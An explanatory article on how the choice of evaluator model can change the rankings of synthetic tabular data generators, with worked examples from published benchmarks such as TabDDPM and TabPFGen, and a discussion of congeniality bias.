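# How the choice of evaluator can bias comparisons between generative models

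## What does it mean to score one model with another?

A generative model, or generator, learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs, molecules, sentences or rows of a table, and then produces new examples of the same kind. Researchers regularly rank generators against each other, usually with a second model, the evaluator, that gives their output a numerical score. An evaluator may score some generators higher for reasons that have little to do with the general quality of their output, in which case a different evaluator could rank a different generator first. Papers nonetheless tend to treat the evaluator as a detail of the experimental setup.

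Synthetic tables are the main case. A hospital that cannot publish its patients' records can fit a generator to them and publish the generator's output instead. Anyone choosing between generators wants to know which one makes the most useful table.

### Why generated data is hard to score

Scoring an ordinary predictor is simple because its outputs can be checked against known answers. A generator's output has no correct answer to compare it with, since a synthetic patient, for example, corresponds to no real patient. People can look at a generated face and notice a missing ear, but this kind of inspection works badly for tables and signals. Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017), in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, pointed out that the intensive-care readings they worked with could look completely random to anyone without medical training.

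The obvious statistical alternative is likelihood, meaning the probability that the generator assigns to real examples it has not seen. For many generators nobody can compute this in practice, and even a correct likelihood can mislead. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, set out a short argument to this effect. Take a good model p and a bad model q that emits noise, and build a mixture that draws from p 1% of the time and from q the other 99%. Almost everything the mixture produces is garbage. Yet for any real image x,

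log(0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)) ≥ log p(x) − log 100.

The mixture therefore loses at most log 100, or about 4.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), of log-likelihood, while differences between models can reach thousands of nats even for images of 32 by 32 pixels. A lookup table of stored training images is just as easy to construct and fails in the opposite way, giving convincing pictures but a poor likelihood on new images. Theis and colleagues concluded that researchers should evaluate a generator directly on its intended application.

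### Train on synthetic, test on real

Synthetic tables are often used to train predictors. Hyland and colleagues turned this use into a test, which they named "Train on Synthetic, Test on Real" (TSTR). The Adult dataset, which contains US census records labelled as high or low income, can serve as an example, with the row counts used in *TabDDPM* (Kotelnikov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022).

1. Split the real table into 26,048 training rows, 6,513 validation rows and 16,281 test rows.
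2. Fit the generator to the training rows.
3. Sample a synthetic table from the generator, labels included. (Hyland and colleagues fed the real training labels to the generator and had it produce matching features. A generator can also produce the label as one more column.)
4. Train a predictor on the synthetic table alone.
5. Run that predictor on the real test rows and score its answers.

The validation rows are used later, during tuning. If the synthetic table has preserved the relation between the features and the label, a predictor trained on it should do nearly as well as one trained on real rows. Hyland and colleagues tested this with a classifier for images of handwritten digits, which had an accuracy of 0.991 when trained on real data and 0.975 when trained on synthetic data. They also tried the reverse, training on real data and testing on synthetic data, and got 0.988. They considered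 the reverse test less interesting because it misses mode collapse, the failure in which a generator produces only a narrow range of outputs. A good classifier will label those few outputs correctly, so its accuracy won't reveal that others are missing.

Later papers use other names for the TSTR score. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN*, called it machine learning efficacy, and Kotelnikov and colleagues called it machine learning efficiency. Xu and colleagues averaged it over several predictors because they were not trying to find the best one.

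When the target is a class, the usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged rows that really are positive) and recall (the share of positive rows that the predictor flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A predictor with precision 0.9 and recall 0.1 has an F1 score of 0.18, well below the two numbers' simple average of 0.5. F1 matters most when one class is rare. On a credit-card fraud dataset, two of Xu and colleagues' predictors trained on real rows had nearly equal accuracies, 99.93% and 99.89%, but their F1 scores were 76.00% and 66.67%.

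When the target is a number, the usual score is R2. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the predictor's total squared error to the total squared error of always guessing the average. Perfect prediction gives 1 and always guessing the average gives 0. R2 has no lower limit, since predictions can be arbitrarily bad. The documentation for *r2_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, includes an example where the true values are 1, 2 and 3, the predictions are 3, 2 and 1, and R2 is −3.

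Because R2 has no lower bound, one very low score can dominate an average. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, predictors trained on VeeGAN's synthetic rows had an average R2 of about −6.5 million on the popularity of news articles, compared with 0.14 for training on real rows. The average covers two predictors, so at least one must have scored about −6.5 million or worse, but the average doesn't show whether the other did tolerably well.

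### Which models do the scoring

Any predictor can be used in step 4, but a few are common. Logistic regression multiplies each column by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, so its boundary between two classes is straight. Linear or ridge regression does the same job for numerical targets. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about single columns, such as whether age exceeds 40. Single trees tend to overfit, meaning they fit chance patterns in their training rows. A random forest averages many trees, each grown with some randomness. scikit-learn's *Ensemble methods* explains that some of the trees' errors then cancel out. Gradient boosting also combines many trees but grows them one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it. XGBoost and CatBoost are the most common implementations, and CatBoost has special handling for categorical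 columns. A multilayer perceptron is a basic neural network made of layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step between them.

Evaluators that share an architecture or a training origin form an evaluator family. XGBoost and CatBoost belong to the gradient-boosted tree family, and the multilayer perceptron belongs to the neural network family.

These predictors differ widely in strength. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public benchmark that compares them on 51 datasets, and *TabAbax* (2026) gives its standings as of November 2026. The standings use Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head results, as in chess. Tuned CatBoost is rated 1,157.9, RealMLP (a modern multilayer perceptron) 1,146.4, tuned XGBoost 1,089.5, a tuned random forest 939.9 and tuned linear models 917.8. On the usual Elo scale, the gap between CatBoost and the random forest means that CatBoost wins nearly four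 comparisons in five. Kotelnikov and colleagues could reasonably describe CatBoost as state of the art in 2022, but other systems have since overtaken it. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the top ten places all belonged either to systems that select and combine models automatically or to tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables in advance and need no retraining for a new one.

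An overall rating also hides large reversals between datasets. In Xu and colleagues' results for models trained on real rather than generated rows, a decision tree reached 82.25% accuracy on a forest cover dataset and a multilayer perceptron reached 70.06%. On handwritten digits stored as a table of pixels, the tree reached 86.08% and the perceptron 97.28%.

For images, the evaluator is usually a feature extractor, a network already trained to recognise photographs, which converts each picture into a list of numbers. A score such as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) then measures how far the numbers for generated pictures are from those for real ones. For molecules, a property predictor estimates from the structure whether a molecule would, for instance, be toxic or bind to a given protein. For text, a language-model judge grades an answer or picks the better of two. The TSTR predictor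 is trained afresh on the generated data each time, whereas a feature extractor or a judge is normally trained beforehand and kept fixed, so it brings whatever it learned then to every comparison.

### Tuning, and what test data cannot protect against

A hyperparameter is a setting the developer chooses before training starts, such as the number of layers in a network or the size of each learning step. Tuning means trying many combinations and keeping the best. *TLRD* (2026), a paper about prediction from tables, follows the standard routine for a predictor. It runs 50 trials of XGBoost or CatBoost on each dataset, uses the validation rows to choose one, and scores that one on the test rows. The separate test rows are necessary because the chosen trial did best partly by luck, so its validation score will tend to be too high.

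Each tuning trial fits a generator with some combination of settings, samples a synthetic table from it, trains an evaluator on that table and scores the evaluator on the real validation rows. The evaluator used in these trials is the tuning evaluator. An evaluator that played no part in tuning or training the generator is a held-out evaluator. Hyland and colleagues, who introduced TSTR, included an optional line in their pseudocode for optimising the generator on the classifier's performance if validation data is available. Kotelnikov and colleagues used CatBoost as the tuning evaluator for both their generator, TabDDPM, and its rivals, and ran 50 trials for TabDDPM.

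Test rows guard against settings that did well on the validation rows by luck, but they don't remove bias from the evaluator. If CatBoost is used both to choose the settings on the validation rows and to compute the final score on the test rows, any setting that specifically suits CatBoost will keep its advantage. Kotelnikov and colleagues recognized this risk and ran a check for it.

### Strictness and bias

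Two evaluators can give very different scores and still rank generators in the same order. In *Beyond Realism*, Simionescu and Costa (2026) describe the classifier as an evaluation instrument and warn that changing it may change the results. In one set of experiments, they damaged data in controlled ways and checked whether adding it to a real training set still helped enough to pass a threshold. With Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, 50.0% of runs failed the check, and with logistic regression 48.2% did. No runs failed with k-nearest neighbours or a support vector classifier. These failure rates alone don't show whether changing the classifier would reverse the order of any two generators, because naive Bayes may raise the failure rate equally for all of them.

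A standard decomposition from statistics, the two-way analysis of variance, separates the possibilities. For generator g and evaluator e,

score(g, e) = mean + generator effect(g) + evaluator effect(e) + interaction(g, e) + noise.

The mean is the average score over all pairs. The generator effect is how far g's average score across evaluators is above or below that mean, and the evaluator effect is how lenient or strict e is on average across generators. The interaction is the remaining part of the score that is specific to the pair, excluding noise. When two generators are scored by the same evaluator, the mean and the evaluator effect cancel in the difference between their scores. A strict evaluator lowers every score by the same amount, which doesn't change the ranking, so only the interaction and the noise can put generators in a different order from their generator effects.

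An invented example, with the noise left out:

| | CatBoost | Logistic regression | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.730 |
| Generator B | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.740 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.735 |

Logistic regression gives scores 0.11 lower on average than CatBoost, but this difference alone doesn't change which model ranks higher. Averaged over both evaluators, A trails B by 0.01. Under CatBoost, however, A leads by 0.02, because the interaction adds 0.015 to A's score and subtracts 0.015 from B's, shifting the gap by 0.03 in A's favor. A paper that reported only the CatBoost scores would therefore rank A above B.

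Evaluator-specific bias is the part of a generator's score that comes from its match with one evaluator and disappears under other suitable evaluators. It appears in the interaction term, but the two are not the same. For someone who intends to use only CatBoost, the extra 0.015 is a real benefit and a reason to prefer A. The other evaluators must also be suitable. If logistic regression cannot represent the pattern in the data, A's low score under it may reflect that limitation more than A's quality. Interaction terms can also arise without any change in ranking, as when one evaluator halves every gap between generators.

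Noise is a more practical problem. The same generator produces a different table on each draw, and many predictors come out slightly different on each training run, so one run per generator-predictor pair isn't enough to distinguish an interaction from chance. For each score, Kotelnikov and colleagues sampled five synthetic tables and trained the predictor ten times on each, for a total of 50 runs. Such repeats still share one set of test rows, so averaging them doesn't remove the effect of any quirks in those rows.

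Researchers usually use Kendall's tau to measure how similarly two evaluators rank the same generators. They count the pairs of generators that both evaluators put in the same order, subtract the number of pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide the result by the total number of pairs. Suppose one evaluator ranks three generators A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. They agree on the order of A and B and of A and C, but disagree on B and C, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1.

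With three generators, tau can take only four values, and a random ranking would match perfectly one time in six, so a high tau from a small comparison is weak evidence. Tau also gives no extra weight to first place. If two evaluators rank ten generators the same way except for the order of the top two, tau is 43/45, or about 0.96, even though they disagree about which is best.

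## Does the ranking of tabular data generators change with the classifier?

The ranking changes with the classifier quite often, though more in the middle and lower places than at the top. The most detailed evidence comes from Kotelnikov and colleagues, who scored the same generators twice with different predictors and published both sets of results.

### The same generators, scored twice

The comparison covers five generators. TVAE is a variational autoencoder, which compresses each row into a short code and learns to rebuild rows from such codes. CTABGAN and its successor CTABGAN+ are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces rows while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. SMOTE places a new row on the line between a real row and one of its near neighbours, without using a neural network. TabDDPM, which the paper introduces, is a diffusion model.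 It starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a plausible row remains.

The paper's text gives the number of datasets as 15, but the results cover 16. They range from a diabetes table with 491 training rows to a table of Facebook comment counts with 157,638. Ten have a class as the target and use F1, while the other six have a number as the target and use R2. CTABGAN can't handle numerical targets, so the comparison on those six includes only four generators.

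Every generator has two scores on each dataset. The weak-model average is the mean score of decision trees, random forests, logistic regression (ridge regression for numerical targets) and a small multilayer perceptron, nearly all at scikit-learn's default settings. The text lists these four types, but the results heading refers to five models. The CatBoost score uses only CatBoost, tuned on each dataset with 100 trials. Each score is the average of 50 runs, with a ± figure that is presumably the standard deviation across them.

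The two scores therefore differ in several ways. CatBoost is a stronger model, was itself tuned, and was also used to evaluate every generator during tuning. The weak-model score averages over quite different predictors. If the two scores disagree, the choice of evaluator matters, but the disagreement doesn't show which of these differences is responsible.

### A full reversal on MiniBooNE

The clearest disagreement is on MiniBooNE, a particle-physics dataset with 83,240 training rows and 50 numerical columns.

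| Training rows from | Weak-model average (F1) | Rank | Tuned CatBoost (F1) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVAE | 0.880 ± 0.002 | 1 | 0.912 ± 0.001 | 3 |
| CTABGAN+ | 0.867 ± 0.002 | 2 | 0.892 ± 0.002 | 4 |
| SMOTE | 0.860 ± 0.001 | 3 | 0.932 ± 0.001 | 2 |
| CTABGAN | 0.856 ± 0.003 | 4 | 0.889 ± 0.002 | 5 |
| TabDDPM | 0.850 ± 0.004 | 5 | 0.936 ± 0.001 | 1 |
| Real data | 0.850 ± 0.004 | | 0.934 ± 0.000 | |

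TabDDPM moves from last place under the weak models to first under CatBoost. The two scores agree on four of the ten pairs of generators. Under both, TVAE beats CTABGAN+ and CTABGAN, and CTABGAN loses to CTABGAN+ and SMOTE. They disagree on the other six pairs, which are TabDDPM against each of its four rivals and SMOTE against TVAE and CTABGAN+. Kendall's tau is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2, so the weak models' ranking is a slightly worse guide to CatBoost's than a random ordering would be on average.

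The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. TVAE leads TabDDPM by 0.030 under the weak models and trails it by 0.024 under CatBoost, while no ± figure in the table exceeds 0.004. The test set has 26,013 rows, so a few unusual rows couldn't produce gaps this large.

I think the last row of the table is the most informative because it provides a sanity check on both scores.

Under the weak models, four of the five synthetic tables score higher than the real data the generators learned from, and TabDDPM's table ties with the real data. A perfect copy of the real distribution would therefore have tied for last. TabDDPM's scores are almost identical to the real data's under both evaluators (0.850 against 0.850 under the weak models, and 0.936 against 0.934 under CatBoost). Ranking the generators by how close they come to the real data's score, instead of by highest score, would put TabDDPM first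 under the weak models and tied for first with SMOTE under CatBoost. So part of the reversal depends on whether the goal is to get the highest score or to match the real data's.

The weak-model average also obscures differences between the models. If it covers five models, a lead of 0.030 could mean that all five score slightly higher with TVAE's rows, or that one scores 0.15 higher and the other four show no difference.

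### One failing predictor can decide an average

On California Housing, where the task is to predict house prices, the ranking of TVAE and CTABGAN+ reverses when the evaluator changes. R2 averaged over the weak models is −13.0 for TVAE and −7.59 for CTABGAN+, compared with 0.667 for SMOTE and 0.695 for TabDDPM. Under CatBoost, TVAE gets 0.752 and CTABGAN+ gets 0.525.

A short calculation shows how a single very low R2 can produce such averages. Suppose four of five weak models reached 0.6 on TVAE's rows. For the average to be −13.0, the fifth must have scored

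5 × (−13.0) − 4 × 0.6 = −67.4,

which means a squared error about 68 times that of always guessing the average price. The same assumption for CTABGAN+ gives a fifth score of about −40. The 0.6 is invented, and the published averages don't reveal how many models failed. But if the failure was confined to one model, CTABGAN+ ranks above TVAE only because that model failed less badly on its rows, and the other four had no say in the matter. Counting any negative R2 as 0 would turn TVAE's average in this example into 0.48.

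F1 can't distort an average this much because it stays between 0 and 1. If one of five classifiers dropped from 0.85 to 0, the average would fall by 0.17. That would be enough to reorder most of the generators in these comparisons, but the other classifiers' influence would still be visible. On the Facebook dataset, which also uses R2, Kotelnikov and colleagues report only "≪ 0" for TVAE and CTABGAN+ under the weak models, but the two generators score 0.685 and 0.509 under CatBoost.

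### How often the leader changes

The two scores disagree most on MiniBooNE, the only one of the 16 datasets where Kendall's tau between them is negative. The median tau is 0.8, counting ties as neither agreement nor disagreement. The same generator leads under both scores on nine datasets if we count Higgs, where TabDDPM leads under the weak models and ties with SMOTE under CatBoost. Two unrelated rankings would agree on the leader on about three or four of the 16.

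In four of the seven changes of leader (on Abalone, California Housing, Default and Insurance), the lead passes between TabDDPM and SMOTE. In the other three, TabDDPM replaces CTABGAN+ or TVAE. The conference version of the paper, which Kotelnikov and colleagues published in 2023, adds CTGAN, an older GAN, but only to the CatBoost scores, where it leads on Default with 0.699. The number of datasets with a stable leader remains nine.

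Several of these changes may be noise. On Diabetes, for example, CTABGAN+ leads under the weak models with 0.727 ± 0.023, and TabDDPM is fourth with 0.675 ± 0.011. Under CatBoost, TabDDPM leads with 0.740 ± 0.020 and CTABGAN+ follows with 0.734 ± 0.020. Tau is exactly 0, almost as low as on MiniBooNE. But TabDDPM's lead of 0.006 is less than a third of either ± figure, and the test set has only 154 rows. With that many rows, an accuracy of about 75% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Comparing generators on the same rows cancels some of that error, but hardly enough to make a difference of 0.006 meaningful.

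One rough filter accepts a change of leader only if, under both scores, the gap between the old and new leaders exceeds the sum of their ± figures. Three of the seven changes pass: those on MiniBooNE, California Housing and Cardio, a cardiovascular disease dataset. California Housing passes narrowly, since SMOTE leads TabDDPM by only 0.004 under CatBoost.

TabDDPM wins most often under both scores. It leads on eight datasets under the weak models, and on eight plus a tie on Higgs under CatBoost in the original five-way comparison. For any particular dataset, though, there is a real chance that the two scores favor different generators.

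### A stable winner above an unstable field

In *TabPFGen*, Ma, Dankar and colleagues (2024) tested whether their generator's lead depended on the classifier used to evaluate it. TabPFGen generates rows using TabPFN, a network pretrained to predict labels in tables it hasn't seen before. They drew four random hyperparameter settings each for XGBoost, random forest and logistic regression. They then tested augmentation rather than TSTR, adding each generator's rows to the real training rows and measuring the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive row above a random negative one.

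Averaged over 18 small datasets, TabPFGen came first among seven generators in all 12 tests, with margins between 0.004 and 0.024. Each setting had only one run, so the smallest margins are weak evidence on their own. But the 12 wins covered three types of classifier, which is good evidence that no single evaluator was responsible for the result.

The ranking below first place does change with the classifier. With XGBoost and random forest, TabDDPM was second or tied for second in seven of eight settings and third in the other. With logistic regression, it was last in three settings and sixth in the fourth. The paper's main results, which average three runs, show the same pattern. TabDDPM's AUC with random forest was 0.911, just behind TabPFGen's 0.912. With logistic regression, its AUC was 0.885, the lowest of the seven, and the next lowest was 0.901.

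The effect can be large. On a dataset of vehicle silhouettes, adding TabDDPM's rows cut logistic regression's AUC from 0.937 to 0.747 but barely changed the AUC of XGBoost (0.928 to 0.923) or random forest (0.919 to 0.924). A researcher who used only tree-based evaluators would have concluded that these rows were harmless.

TabDDPM does not always rank higher with tree-based classifiers. When Ma and colleagues replaced all the real rows with synthetic ones, it came third with logistic regression and fifth with random forest. Tau between those two rankings is about 0.71. TabDDPM also ran with fixed hyperparameters in these tests, whereas Kotelnikov and colleagues tuned it for each dataset.

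TabPFGen's lead looks less secure on individual datasets. In the augmentation results, no generator leads outright under all three classifiers (XGBoost, random forest and logistic regression) on any of the 18 datasets. TabPFGen is the sole leader on eight datasets with XGBoost but on only three with random forest. Many of the gaps are in the third or fourth decimal place, and these results have no error bars, so noise probably explains much of the change in ranking. The averages are more trustworthy, but they only describe performance across all 18 datasets.

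### Newer benchmarks

*Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff in Tabular Data Generation via In-Context Learning* (Han, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers that report results for each predictor separately. It introduces DiffICL, a diffusion model pretrained on more than 800 other tables, and compares it with six rivals on 14 datasets, using TSTR and five runs. TabSYN and TabDiff are also diffusion models. The scores below are percentages that average AUC for classification and R2 for regression.

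| Generator | XGBoost | CatBoost | Random forest | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffICL | 74.0 | 74.6 | 73.4 | 73.5 |
| TabSYN | 71.4 | 72.8 | 72.0 | 67.8 |
| TVAE | 68.6 | 70.2 | 69.5 | 68.1 |
| TabDDPM | 68.1 | 71.0 | 69.3 | 68.9 |
| TabDiff | 64.8 | 67.7 | 64.9 | 66.5 |
| CTGAN | 42.8 | 46.1 | 44.6 | 45.6 |
| CTABGAN+ | 36.5 | 46.4 | 41.4 | 48.3 |

DiffICL ranks first with every predictor. TabSYN ranks second with all three tree-based predictors and fourth with the perceptron, but its perceptron score has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which is larger than the gap to second place. TVAE and TabDDPM swap places depending on the predictor, as do the two GANs at the bottom. XGBoost and random forest give identical rankings. Tau between XGBoost and CatBoost is 0.81, no higher than between CatBoost and the perceptron, even though XGBoost and CatBoost belong to the same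 family.

A larger change in rank occurs on the nine datasets where GReaT, a language model that writes table rows as text, also worked. GReaT was fifth of eight with XGBoost, at 61.9 ± 3.7, and second with the perceptron, at 64.2 ± 1.3. These spreads are again wide enough that the exact ranks shouldn't be taken too seriously.

The predictors agree on which generators are bad, as any reasonable predictors would, but disagree on how to rank the better ones. Han and colleagues describe the predictors' scores as strongly correlated and conclude that the predictors assess synthetic data consistently. However, correlation can be high despite such disagreements when some generators are much worse than others. In the table above, the correlation between the XGBoost and perceptron columns is about 0.97, mostly because both put the two GANs some 20 points or more below everything else. Tau between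 the same columns is only 0.62. The baselines' scores should also be read with caution, because Han and colleagues chose each baseline's training checkpoint partly by its XGBoost score.

Other recent benchmarks don't report their results in a way that shows whether the ranking changes with the classifier. Kindji, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues (2025), in *Tabular Data Generation Models*, ran up to 300 tuning trials per generator on each split of 16 datasets, but adopted the CatBoost-only score from Kotelnikov and colleagues. *How Well Does Your Tabular Generator Learn the Structure of Tabular Data?* (2025) averages over six predictors to reduce the bias from any one of them. An average may well be fairer, but it hides how much the predictors disagree, so readers can't tell whether averaging was needed.

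Manousakas and Aydöre (2023), in *On the Usefulness of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation*, trained generators on 10%, 50% and 100% of the real rows and scored them with AutoGluon, a system that combines many predictors automatically. The order of the neural generators changed little with the amount of data, so a ranking is less likely to be an accident of dataset size. This result doesn't show whether the ranking would change with a different evaluator.

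### When synthetic rows beat real ones

The choice of classifier also affects how synthetic data compares with real data, which matters when deciding whether to release it. Kotelnikov and colleagues found that training on TabDDPM's rows beat training on real rows on 11 of 16 datasets with the weak models, but on only five of 16 with CatBoost and five of 15 with a tuned multilayer perceptron. CatBoost and the perceptron come from different families but give similar counts, which suggests that a predictor's strength matters here at least as much as its family.

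In *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data*, Yavo, Khoury and colleagues (2026) compared CTGAN and TVAE one classifier at a time. They trained both generators on three datasets (credit-card defaults, Adult and Cardio), then trained eight classifiers on real or synthetic rows and tested them on real rows. On Adult, training on synthetic rows usually changed the AUC by less than 2 or 3%. On the credit data, several classifiers lost up to 3 or 4%.

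On Cardio, by contrast, logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis, naive Bayes, k-nearest neighbours and a support vector machine all did better with synthetic rows than with real ones, and some linear models gained 5 to 8%. A single decision tree, random forest and XGBoost all did slightly worse. Both CTGAN and TVAE produced this pattern, so it is a reversal between synthetic and real data rather than between the two generators. A paper that used only logistic regression would have reported that the synthetic table was better than the real one.

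Kotelnikov and colleagues report scores that fit this well, for what appears to be the same dataset (70,000 rows and the same mix of columns). All five generators beat the real data's 0.683 under their weak models, but none reaches the real data's 0.738 under CatBoost, although TabDDPM comes within 0.001.

Yavo and colleagues suggest that the generators smooth the data. They estimated the density around each row from its distance to the 20 nearest real rows. On Cardio, the variance of this density was 30.7 for real rows and about 6.3 for synthetic ones, so the synthetic table had fewer tight clusters and isolated outliers. Simple classifiers may learn more easily from such a table, while tree-based models lose some of the fine detail they could have used. Yavo and colleagues warn that this smoothing could also remove rare kinds of patient.

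The explanation is plausible, but three datasets are too few to establish it. On the credit data, TVAE reduced the variance of the density by a factor of about three without a comparable gain for linear models. A single decision tree also did slightly better there with TVAE's rows than with real ones, the opposite of what happened on Cardio.

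## Why do evaluators disagree about the same data?

Evaluators disagree mainly because generators make different mistakes, and each evaluator is sensitive to only some of them. Predictors differ in the relations they can use and in how easily they overfit. A generator may also share assumptions with one evaluator but not another.

Some apparent disagreements come from mismatched scoring conventions. In *PATE-TabTransGAN*, Youssef and Woźniak (2026) compared their generator with three rivals on the Adult census data. It led on AUC, with 0.65 against at most 0.52, but trailed on the area under the precision-recall curve, with 0.40 against 0.75 to 0.77. On this second measure, a random ranking's score equals the share of rows counted as positive. Youssef and Woźniak had counted high earners (24% of rows) as positive, while the rivals' scores, copied from an older paper, look as if that paper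 had counted low earners (76%). When they switched to low earners, their score rose to 0.80. They couldn't inspect the older paper's code, but this difference in convention is enough to explain the gap.

### Relations that a predictor can't use

Suppose a table has two features, x1 and x2, that are each −1 or +1 at random, and a label y that equals x1 times x2 with probability 0.9. Neither feature alone predicts y, since y is +1 half the time whether that feature is −1 or +1. Together they predict y with 90% accuracy, an effect statisticians call an interaction. A third feature, z, equals y with probability 0.7, and its errors are unrelated to x1 and x2.

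Two generators learn this table imperfectly. Generator A keeps only the link between z and y, so its x1 and x2 are pure noise. Generator B keeps only the interaction, so its z is noise. With plenty of training rows, the accuracies on real test rows are:

| Training rows from | Logistic regression | Deep tree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Generator B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
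| Real data | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

In B's table, no single column is related to the label, so logistic regression's best weights are zero and its predictions are no better than coin flips. (A straight boundary can classify three of the four combinations of x1 and x2 correctly, which would give 0.7, but logistic regression fits probabilities and would find that boundary only by luck.) The tree can recover the interaction by splitting on x1 and then on x2 within each branch.

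The ranking of A and B reverses when the evaluator changes. A's table scores as well as the real one under logistic regression, and B's does under the deep tree, even though both generators are flawed.

Averaging the evaluators' scores doesn't settle which generator is better, because the result depends on which evaluators are in the panel. Here the averages tie at 0.70. With a second deep tree in the panel, B wins by 0.77 to 0.70. With a second logistic regression instead, A wins by 0.70 to 0.63.

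The evaluator's family doesn't fully explain the disagreement either. A tree limited to one split would score A at 0.7 and B at about 0.5, as logistic regression does.

Trees can also depend on details that hardly affect a weighted sum. Suppose many people in a real table work exactly 40 hours a week, and a generator spreads them between 39 and 41. A deep tree trained on the synthetic data may split at 40.2 because the synthetic rows on either side happen to have slightly different labels. The real people all fall on the same side of that split, so they all get a prediction fitted to only part of the synthetic group. A shift from 40 to 40.2 barely changes a logistic regression's prediction. Trees can have the same problem with rounded values, or with the extreme values at the end of a column if a generator smooths them.

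Some evidence suggests that such details matter in practice. In *XGenBoost*, Achterberg, Haas and colleagues (2026) describe a generator that cuts each numerical column into 32 bins, predicts a bin, and draws a value within it. When they drew values evenly across the bin instead of following the spacing of the real values, the usefulness score from XGBoost got clearly worse. They didn't repeat the test with a linear evaluator, so the result doesn't show that trees are more sensitive than other predictors.

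### Why a weak predictor can do better on smoothed data

Weak models did better when trained on TabDDPM's rows than on real rows for most of Kotelnikov and colleagues' datasets, and Yavo and colleagues' linear models did better on synthetic heart-disease data than on real data. This can happen even though a generator has no information beyond its training table, because the generator can remove things that a weak predictor handles badly.

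Label noise is one example. Suppose that among similar rows 80% always carry one label and 20% the other, for reasons the features don't capture. No predictor can then do better than 0.8. A tree that keeps splitting until each leaf holds a single row in effect copies the label of a nearby training row. It is right when the copied label and the test label are both the common one or both the rare one:

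0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Now suppose a generator smooths away some of the noise, so that 95% of its synthetic rows carry the common label. The same tree then scores

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77.

The synthetic table is less faithful than the real one, but it scores nine points higher. A better-regularised tree, with 50 rows in each leaf, would predict the common label almost every time and score 0.8 on both tables. The example is plausible because scikit-learn's decision trees by default keep splitting until every leaf contains only one class.

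Rigid models have a different weakness, which is sensitivity to extreme values. Suppose 1,000 blood-pressure readings have an average of 120 and a standard deviation of 15. If a clerk enters ten of them as 1,200, the standard deviation rises to about 108. Analysts usually divide each column by its standard deviation before fitting a logistic regression, so the difference between a normal and a high reading shrinks to about a seventh of what it was. The model then needs a weight seven times larger to make the same predictions, and the usual penalty on squared weights is about 50 times larger for such a weight. Training on data from a generator that never produces a reading of 1,200 avoids this problem. It helps a decision tree little, because the typing errors don't change the order of the other readings.

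These calculations show how smoothing could raise a weak predictor's score, but not that it explains the published results. Neither Kotelnikov and colleagues nor Yavo and colleagues ran an experiment that isolates the cause. If smoothing is the cause, a weak evaluator may rank a generator that cleans the data above one that copies it faithfully, while a well-tuned evaluator may not.

### Congeniality bias

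The remaining cause is a match between the generator's assumptions and the evaluator's. The best evidence for it comes from research on estimating how much a treatment helps different kinds of patient. *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2023) studies how researchers choose between methods for making these estimates. A patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, so nobody observes the difference between the two outcomes, and the estimates can't be checked against it. A common workaround is to fit another estimator on held-out data and score each candidate by how close its estimates come to that estimator's. Curth and van der Schaar call this a plug-in criterion, and it has the same role as an evaluator of generators.

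They define congeniality bias as the advantage such a criterion may give to candidates structurally similar to its own estimator. The term comes from psychology, where it means people's preference for information that fits their existing beliefs.

Suppose the true effect for a patient is t and the plug-in estimate is t + b, where b is the error from fitting a straight line to a curved relation. A candidate that also fits a straight line will estimate roughly t + b, so its distance from the plug-in is close to zero. An accurate candidate that estimates t is a distance b away and gets a worse score. Fitting the plug-in to separate patients doesn't remove this error, because it comes from the model's form, not the sample.

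Curth and van der Schaar tested for this bias with simulated treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effects. Their ten candidates were five estimation strategies, each built once with linear regression and once with XGBoost. The simplest strategy, the S-learner, fits a single model with the treatment as an input. The T-learner fits separate models to treated and untreated patients. The simulations covered 12 conditions with 20 runs each, and some conditions suited linear models better than others did.

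Curth and van der Schaar looked at what each criterion chose when it missed the best candidate, since picking the true best isn't a bias. Several plug-in criteria disproportionately chose candidates that used their own strategy, most clearly the S-learner and an extended version of it. Almost all linear criteria tended to choose linear candidates, and XGBoost criteria tended to choose XGBoost candidates. They show these shares as bars and give no percentages.

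One of their additional benchmarks gives a better idea of how large the effect is. The table shows that benchmark's most complex setting, with 3,000 patients and ten simulations.

| Strategy (linear version) | Error of this candidate | Error of the candidates its plug-in criterion chose |
|---|---|---|
| S-learner | 2.54 | 2.53 |
| Extended S-learner | 1.93 | 1.91 |
| T-learner | 1.91 | 1.89 |
| DR-learner | 1.90 | 1.92 |
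| R-learner | 1.91 | 1.99 |

The errors in the first column are relative to the XGBoost T-learner, and those in the second are relative to the candidate that best predicted the observed outcomes. In this setting, that candidate was within about 2% of the best possible choice, so the two scales are nearly the same.

The linear S-learner was by far the worst of the ten candidates. No other candidate had an average error above 1.93, so its plug-in criterion must have selected it almost every time. The other four criteria evidently selected linear candidates too, even though three XGBoost candidates had little more than half the error. Several linear candidates had similar errors, so these criteria may have selected any of them.

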